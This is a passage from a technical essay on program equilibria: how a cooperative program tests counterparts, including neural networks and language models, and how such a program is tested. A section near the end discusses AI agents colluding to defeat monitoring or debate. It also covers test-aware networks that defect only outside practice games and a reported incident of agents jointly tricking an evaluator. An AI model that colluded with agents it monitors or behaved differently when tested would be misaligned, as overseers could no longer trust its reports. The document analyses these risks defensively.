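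A proof that a network cooperates would normally have to follow its calculation through all the weights, so the proof would be far too long for any budget discussed so far. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the weights but wouldn't make the claim easier to prove.

The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't need a proof, but it needs the network's weights, enough computing power to run them, and the exact input the network will receive in the real game. For a language model, that input may include a long prompt, web search results and random numbers. If any of these differ, the simulated action may differ from the real one. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, in which case M can only send the model questions.

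### Cooperating with similar networks

M could contain a network that reads other networks, but this is hard to train. When two networks read each other, at least one must read a network at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the counterpart's code with a single number that measures how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply this number.

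In the simplest version, each developer chooses a threshold θ, and the program cooperates if the measured difference is at most θ. The measured difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. With the payoffs used here, it is an equilibrium for both developers to choose θ = 1, and both programs then always cooperate. Suppose one developer lowers the threshold to 0.9. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so that developer's program cooperates 80% of the time and the other program 90% of the time. The developer who changed the threshold gets 1 + 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 2.9 points instead of 3.

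The two developers have to choose the same threshold, and any shared value above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium. If M uses 1 and its counterpart uses 0.5, M cooperates half the time and the counterpart never does. M then gets 0.5 points and the counterpart gets 2.5, so this test isn't sound.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with the right measure, a single number for how different the players are can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to. The measure in their proof works much like CliqueBot, since it is 0 if both players use the agreed programs and 1 if either doesn't. For more natural measures, they prove that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

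They also tested whether networks can learn this kind of cooperation. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each action is a complicated function that the network has to learn. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. They trained two networks in turn, each to maximize its payoff against the other. The 26 runs generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar counterparts doesn't raise a network's payoff until its counterpart does the same, so training didn't lead either network to start.

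Oesterheld and colleagues solved this by first training each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. After this preparation, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

The prepared networks cooperated almost fully at first, but they lost some of that cooperation while training against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not teach a network to recognize a competent defector. An even harder case for M would be a copy of a cooperative network retrained to defect only in the real game, because a measure of difference that used other inputs would be close to zero.

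### Learning with access to each other's parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, return to full access but replace programs with adjustable numbers. In their simplest model, each player has one parameter θ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

σ(θ_own + γ θ_other),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behavior responds to the other's parameter. Both parameters start near 0, so both players cooperate about half the time. Each player then repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

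Near this starting point, a small increase in θ that raises a player's own probability of cooperating by x raises the other player's by γx. With the payoffs used here, this costs x points and gains 3γx. The players therefore learn to cooperate if γ is above 1/3 and to defect if it is below. Todorov and colleagues prove the general formula

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for being that cooperator. Their own Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 5, which gives γ* = 3/7. In simulations with 20 random starts for each value of γ, learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted point.

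Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, however. With γ = 0.7 and the payoffs used here, both parameters rise towards 5 and both players almost always cooperate. But if one player then switches its parameter to −4, it cooperates 38% of the time while the other cooperates 90% of the time, and its payoff rises from about 3 to 3.32. Todorov and colleagues found the same problem at γ = 0.7 with their own payoffs, but mutual cooperation was an equilibrium at γ = 1.5.

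They then added a very small neural network to the formula and let the players learn the coupling too. The players reached high payoffs when the coupling started at 1.5, but when it started at 0 they didn't reliably learn to cooperate, much like the unprepared networks in the 2023 experiments. These results are more useful for training two networks together than for recognizing a stranger, because they assume that both players respond to each other in the same way and can see all of each other's parameters.

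### Language models that read and write programs

A language model can predict what a counterpart will do by reading its source code, without a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The table shows how often some of the models were right.

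| Model | Original code | No comments, class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

All these models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better. As a group, the models were less accurate on programs that act at random.

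Removing comments and names made little difference to the best models. M could therefore remove them from every program before a language model reads it, so that a defector can't mislead the model with friendly names or a comment addressed to it. This would have reduced o4-mini's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that a program may cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect against M. M's developer needs to know how accurately a model predicts cooperation with M, which the experiment didn't measure. Suppose that 30% of M's encounters are with conditional cooperators and 70% with defectors, and that the model misclassifies 12% of each group. Using the earlier formula and ignoring running costs, the test is worth 2 × 0.264 − 0.084 = 0.444 points per encounter. It remains worthwhile until about 75% of the defectors can fool the model, which could happen quickly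 if they all copy a trick that works.

Language models can also write the programs that play. In a second experiment from the same paper, pairs of agents based on Kimi K2 wrote Python programs over ten rounds, revising them after seeing each other's code and results. The experimenters told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

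The deceptive agents tried to exploit their counterparts most often, and only they regularly wrote misleading code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected the counterpart's code most in the first round of writing. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what they had already seen, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat. In simulated populations of these agents, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the plain payoff maximizers took over in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

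Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write the best reply it could to the counterpart's program, then improve it using error messages and scores. The two sides took turns doing this and quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games. In a harder food-gathering game, a few attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell towards the end. Both players wanted the same outcome in all these games, so, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither had a reason to deceive the other.

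These experiments suggest a way around the problem of unreadable weights. A network can write a short program that chooses the action, and M can apply its ordinary tests to that program without knowing anything about the network. This works only if the network can't replace or override the program after submitting it, so M still needs an organizer or attestation to ensure that the submitted program is the one that plays.

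### Acting on partial information

If a network's developer refuses to let a program decide, M might know only that the counterpart is probably one of several designs. M could then use the rule from Duclaux and colleagues' version of FairBot. Under this rule, M receives a probability for each possible design and cooperates if the designs that provably cooperate have a total probability of at least α, the caution parameter.

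Suppose M follows this rule against a FairBot, a CIMCIC or a disguised DefectBot. Each row of the table shows the belief M would receive about one of these counterparts and what M would do at two levels of caution.

| Real counterpart | FairBot | CIMCIC | DefectBot | Total for cooperators | α = 0.6 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.85 | C | D |
| CIMCIC | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.85 | C | D |
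| Disguised DefectBot | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | C | D |

With α = 0.6, M cooperates with all three, so the DefectBot exploits it. With α = 0.9, M defects against all three. A value of 0.8 would separate them correctly, but to choose it, M's developer would have to know in advance how convincing the disguise is.

If 10% of counterparts are disguised DefectBots and the rest do whatever M does, M averages 2.7 points with α = 0.6 and 1 point with α = 0.9. Setting α = 0.6 remains better until DefectBots make up two thirds of counterparts.

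M can also lose points to an honest program that is more cautious. The rule counts a design as cooperative if it would cooperate when certain that it was facing M, but the actual counterpart is uncertain about M's design. Suppose M uses α = 0.6, the counterpart follows the same rule with α = 0.9, and each assigns a total probability of 0.85 to cooperative designs. M then cooperates and gets 0, while the counterpart defects and gets 4. So developers who use this rule have to coordinate on α as well as on a design.

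### Changes that the other side can't detect

Partial information is useless to M if counterparts can change their behavior without changing the evidence. If each player can always do this, then by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues mentioned earlier, the only outcomes of program equilibria without mixing are the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument is short:

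1. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other in equilibrium.
2. One player switches to a program that looks the same but defects.
3. The other program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. The player who switched now gets 4 points instead of 3, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

Testing a network on practice games can fail if the network recognizes them. Suppose M plays 1,000 practice games with a network and requires cooperation in all of them. A network that defects at random in 1% of games has about one chance in 23,000 of passing. But a network that can recognize practice games can pass every time and then defect in the real one. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter defection only if the network can't tell the real situation from a test. They connect this with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to notice when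 someone is testing them.

Cooperation may still be possible if the other side can detect some changes. In the eight-program experiment, Duclaux and colleagues compared a signal based on behavior with one based on code. The first made two programs hard to distinguish if they took the same action against most of the library, and the second did so if a few edits would turn one into the other.

The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity each signal had to remove before full cooperation became an equilibrium.

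| Caution (α) | Signal based on behavior | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. Removing 48% of it leaves about as much uncertainty as three equally likely programs would. Code was the more efficient signal at low levels of caution, while behavior was more efficient at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

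Every simulated population reached full cooperation under full transparency and at or above each threshold. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where the behavior-based signal led to endless cycles with about 20% mutual cooperation.

These thresholds depend on one answer to the open question about proof length. With the opposite answer, full cooperation appears both at high transparency and in some separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The programs are also tiny compared with neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues expect large language models to show the same effect but haven't tested this. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, will help agents reason about each other.

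### A rule for networks

M can combine these methods by using the most reliable evidence available:

```
def act_with_network(counterpart, me):
    if submitted_program_will_play(counterpart):
        return act(counterpart.program, me)
    if contract_is_enforced(counterpart):
        return "C"
    if estimated_cooperation(counterpart, me) >= alpha:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If a program will play for the network, M applies its ordinary tests to that program. Otherwise, M cooperates if a mechanism like the Airlock forces the network to cooperate whenever M does. If neither applies, M estimates the probability that the network will cooperate from weaker evidence, such as similarity, practice games and a language model's reading of any published code.

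Much of the information needed to judge this rule doesn't exist yet:

| Evidence | What researchers have found | Error rates still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted program | M's ordinary tests apply | How often a different program or the network itself acts |
| Enforced contract | A formal proof for one agent under one contract | How often the hardware or its model of the world fails |
| Language model's reading of code | 84% to 88% accuracy for o4-mini about cooperation with CooperateBot | Accuracy about M, and with code written to mislead |
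| Similarity | Partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs between networks trained together | False acceptances and false rejections with strangers |
| Practice games | Proof that they can't sustain cooperation if defection outside them is undetectable | How often real networks behave differently outside tests |

The error rate of the combined estimate is also unknown. If similarity and practice games each accepted 10% of defectors and their mistakes were independent, 1% of defectors would pass both. But a copied network that defects only in real games could pass both, so the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

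If M's estimates were accurate and its counterparts either always defected or did whatever M does, the best value of α would be 1/3, because cooperating when the probability of cooperation is p gives M 3p points on average, while defecting gives 1. But if only 30% of the counterparts with an estimate of at least 0.8 cooperate, M averages 0.9 points by cooperating with them, less than it would get by defecting. Defectors can avoid the stronger tests by submitting no program and refusing any contract, so they will probably be more common among the counterparts that reach the estimate. Until someone has measured how many of these counterparts cooperate, a developer who must avoid being exploited should leave the estimate out.

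### When cooperation is collusion

M's developer also has to consider who gains from the cooperation. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on agents to check each other. For example, two models may debate while a person judges the result, or one model may monitor another's work. Duclaux and colleagues warn that these methods fail if the agents collude by coordinating on an outcome that benefits them but defeats the purpose of the check.

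Suppose two agents have both cut corners, and each can either report the other or stay silent. If each is better off reporting, regardless of what the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which silence is cooperation. The people relying on the agents want both to defect by reporting. Two FairBots with large enough budgets would both stay silent, because each could prove that the other would.

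The transparency that helps M cooperate in a trade could therefore help it collude when its job is to monitor another agent. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of safety methods should control what agents can learn about each other. But their thresholds come from eight small programs, so they don't show how much information is safe for real models. Agents built on the same model may also know a lot about each other without reading any code.

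Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to their summary, the agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interests. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a puzzle about how cooperation arises, and don't claim that the agents read each other's code.

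M's developer can reduce the risk by turning off every recognizer when M's task is to check another agent. M would then report what it finds even when it could prove that the other agent would stay silent. Information about the task should come from the people who assigned it, since a counterpart that wants to collude could describe the task falsely.

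## Testing the finished program

A developer can calculate some of M's results before running it. Some faults, such as a proof search that runs out of time, appear only when M plays real programs, and others appear only when somebody tries to exploit it.

### Calculating outcomes world by world

The method used for the earlier WaitFairBot table works for any two modal agents. It comes from provability logic, the logic of □. According to Arbital's *Modal combat*, an algorithm can settle every question in this logic, although the logic cannot express "for all programs". Barasz and colleagues used this method to compute their outcomes, and two of them wrote a program to check the results.

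Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y". The agents are then formulas:

- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))
- TrollBot(X) ↔ □X(DefectBot)

Logicians call each round of the calculation a world. As before, □P is true in a world if P is true in every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so everything is provable there, even a contradiction, which means PA is inconsistent in that world. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and so on. Since all these systems are in fact consistent, an agent's real action is the one it settles on in the higher worlds.

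Löb's theorem holds in this picture because the worlds have a lowest member. If P failed somewhere, there would be a lowest world where it failed. P would be true in every world below that one, so at the lowest failing world □P would be true and "□P → P" would be false. Therefore, if "□P → P" is true in every world, P is too.

PrudentBot's second condition looks complicated, but it only requires the counterpart to defect against DefectBot in every lower world except world 0.

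| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| TrollBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| TrollBot against PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against TrollBot | C | C | C | D | D |

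FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, so it always passes PrudentBot's second test. FairBot and PrudentBot then each cooperate in a given world if the other cooperated in all lower worlds. Both cooperate in world 0, so they cooperate in every world.

TrollBot passes the second test too, because DefectBot defects against DefectBot. But PrudentBot defects against DefectBot in world 1, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot from world 2 on. PrudentBot responds one world later, so both defect from world 3 (the fourth world) on.

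A few lines of Python reproduce the last two rows. They omit the second test because TrollBot always passes it. Python evaluates `all([])` as true, which is correct for world 0.

```
prudent_vs_defect, troll_vs_prudent, prudent_vs_troll = [], [], []
for world in range(5):
    troll = all(prudent_vs_defect)
    prudent = all(troll_vs_prudent)
    troll_vs_prudent.append(troll)
    prudent_vs_troll.append(prudent)
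    prudent_vs_defect.append(world == 0)
```

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, states that a modal agent's behavior eventually stops changing whatever the other player does. The tester can stop when no boxed claim in any of the formulas changes truth value between one world and the next, because nothing will change after that. Once a boxed claim is false in one world, it is false in all higher worlds, so each changes at most once, and with b different boxed claims, b + 2 worlds are always enough. Repeated actions are not a safe reason to stop, since WaitFairBot₂ defects against CooperateBot in worlds 0, 1 and 2, then cooperates in every later world.

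This would have caught the bad veto described earlier, in which M defects if it finds a proof that the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot. Against FairBot, the veto applies in world 0, where everything is provable, and in world 1, because FairBot cooperated with DefectBot in world 0. The veto no longer applies in world 2, but M still defects because FairBot defected against it in world 1, in response to M's defection in world 0. Both agents then defect in every later world.

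The method can also show that two recognizers are equivalent. *Is there only one FairBot* shows this for FairBot's condition and one suggested by James Payor. The developer gains no coverage by including both, at least when proof searches are unlimited.

M as a whole isn't a modal agent, since it compares texts, draws random numbers and limits its searches. The calculation gives the result M's proof-based part should produce, and the developer then has to check that the real program produces it. No equally simple method exists for finite searches. Duclaux and colleagues turned to Lean partly because they consider such arguments "laborious and error-prone by hand".

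### A suite of counterparts

It is easy to forget to test the most obvious matches. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* recommends a FairBot built on Payor's condition, and its author proposed a matching PrudentBot in the comments. The author tried the new FairBot against DefectBot only later. The proof that FairBot defects in this match assumes that the proof system is consistent. The new PrudentBot had to use the same argument where that assumption wasn't available, and the author thought this was probably fatal to the design.

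The following template is for the version of M with the text veto, its own text, the list of accepted texts, the proof test and a final simulation. It lists M's action first. M takes its random numbers as an input. The tester chooses them so that the real M never cooperates outright, which means that any exploitation is a fault. Simulated copies draw their random numbers normally.

| Counterpart | Expected | What another result probably means |
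|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of M | C, C | M has stored its own text wrongly |
| M with a new comment or new variable names | C, C | Only the text comparison works |
| FairBot, CIMCIC | C, C | M is too long for their budgets, or they can't prove that M's veto doesn't apply |
| ε-grounded FairBot | C, C | A simulation times out, or M runs more than one |
| PrudentBot | C, C | M sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, or a proof is too long |
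| CooperateBot | D, C | An accepting test runs before the veto |
| DefectBot | D, D | The veto is broken |
| CliqueBot | D, D | Somebody put CliqueBot on the list |
| M's text with every returned C changed to D | D, D | A comparison skips part of the text |
| DefectBot that mentions its input and contains "I will cooperate with you" | D, D | A test reads comments or looks for keywords |
| Program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text | D, D | The proof search asks about FairBot instead of M |
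| Cooperator that finishes just inside the time limit | C, C | The limit depends on the machine |
| Defector that never finishes | D, D | M cooperates after a timeout |
| Each earlier release of M | C, C | The list contains a release that rejects the new M |

M can choose the right action even when one of its tests is broken. Its final simulation makes it cooperate with nearly every counterpart that the proof test accepts, so a completely broken proof test might not change any action in the table. The tester should therefore record which test accepted each counterpart and also run each recognizer alone.

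The test record should distinguish a failed proof search from a proof that the partner defects. Duclaux and colleagues stress that failing to prove a statement doesn't prove its negation. If M rejects a supported partner because a search failed, the tester can repeat the match with twice the computing budget. If M finds a proof that an honest partner defects, more computing time won't help, and either the partner or M's model of it is wrong.

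The suite itself also needs testing. The developer can plant a fault in M, for example by deleting the check that the free part of a clique member contains only one function, and see whether any match fails. If none does, the suite is missing a counterpart that would expose the fault.

### What 300 clean trials establish

A suite of a few dozen programs can't show how often M fails in a large population. For that, the developer has to sample. Suppose M meets 300 defectors drawn independently from some population, and none exploits it. If a share p of the population can exploit M, the chance of this clean result is

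(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

At p = 1%, that is 4.9%. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If no trial ends in exploitation, the upper bound on the exploitation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. In 300 trials, one exploitation raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

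The number of trials is easy to overstate. Honest counterparts can't exploit M, so if 180 of the 300 are honest, only 120 trials count and the bound for defectors is 2.5%. Repeated games against the same program also don't count as independent trials. If the 300 defectors are minor variations on ten designs, and M treats all variations of a design alike, the sample is effectively ten programs, and ten trials without exploitation give a bound of 26%.

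If M uses its ordinary random numbers and ε = 0.01, it should cooperate outright with about three of 300 defectors that escape the veto, rather than none. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so a count that high would suggest a second way to exploit M.

The bound also applies only to counterparts drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose one defector in a million can exploit M. A random sample of 300 defectors has about a 0.03% chance of including one. But an attacker who can read M's code can search for such a program, and needs only one to exploit M in every encounter.

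### Looking for an exploit

The developer should therefore also pay people to attack M, and give them its full source code. A search program can do part of the work. It starts with a counterpart that M accepts, makes a small change, and checks whether the changed counterpart defects and whether M still accepts it. If a change gets a defector past one more of M's conditions, the program should keep the result as a starting point, even if M still rejects it. People have found bugs in Lean with the help of AI models, so the developer should use such models in the search too.

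An attacker can break only one premise of M's safety argument, that every accepting test is sound. So the attackers should try to get the checker to accept a proof of False, write a program that two parsers read differently, and look for a counterpart that behaves differently when M simulates it.

The clique test illustrates what each method contributes. A proof shows that any two programs with the same shared part cooperate, provided that `shared_part` deletes only the body of one function. Random sampling would almost never produce a defector with a second `act` hidden in the deleted text, but someone reading `shared_part` for ways to break it might try that within minutes.

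A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that M is safe. The developer can report only how much effort went into the search, such as 200 hours of work by people with the source code. A proof covers all counterparts, including those that nobody has imagined, but only if its assumptions about the code are true. Sampling is the weakest of the three against attackers, but it is the best way to measure how often ordinary honest partners fail to get cooperation and how long M takes.

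### Acceptance criteria

An average score hides the most important difference between programs, which is whether defectors can exploit them. Suppose 60% of encounters are with honest partners and 40% are with defectors. Defectors never exploit one version of M, but it fails to cooperate with 10% of the honest partners. Another version cooperates with all the honest partners, but 30% of the defectors exploit it. Both average 2.08 points. If the second version's flaw becomes public and all the defectors use it, its average falls to 1.8, while the first version's stays at 2.08.

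Arbital likewise separates the goals of never being exploited, cooperating wherever mutual cooperation is possible, and exploiting opponents wherever possible. For a program like M, the third matters less than running cost, so the developer should report three results:

| Result | What to report | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Every known exploit, the bound from sampled defectors and how they were chosen, and the effort spent on attacks | No known exploit beyond the ε step, and a sampling bound of at most 0.1% |
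| Missed cooperation | The share of honest partners lost, separately for each supported scheme | None for exact copies, and at most 3% for any other scheme |
| Running cost | The typical number of steps, the 99th percentile and the maximum | 99% of honest games within 10 seconds, and none beyond the step limit |

The thresholds are only examples. As the earlier calculation of a recognizer's value showed, a developer who can withdraw M within a day may accept a known weakness. The developer should still list it.

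The rate of missed cooperation also needs a margin of error. If M misses cooperation with 12 of 400 honest FairBots, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%. To be confident that the true rate is below the threshold, the developer needs either a larger sample or a measured rate well below it.

M should have to meet all three criteria, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Suppose M has no known exploit, runs quickly and loses 1% of FairBots but 40% of PrudentBots. It fails, even if PrudentBots are so rare that they barely affect its average. The developer can either fix the problem or release M without PrudentBot on its published list of supported schemes.
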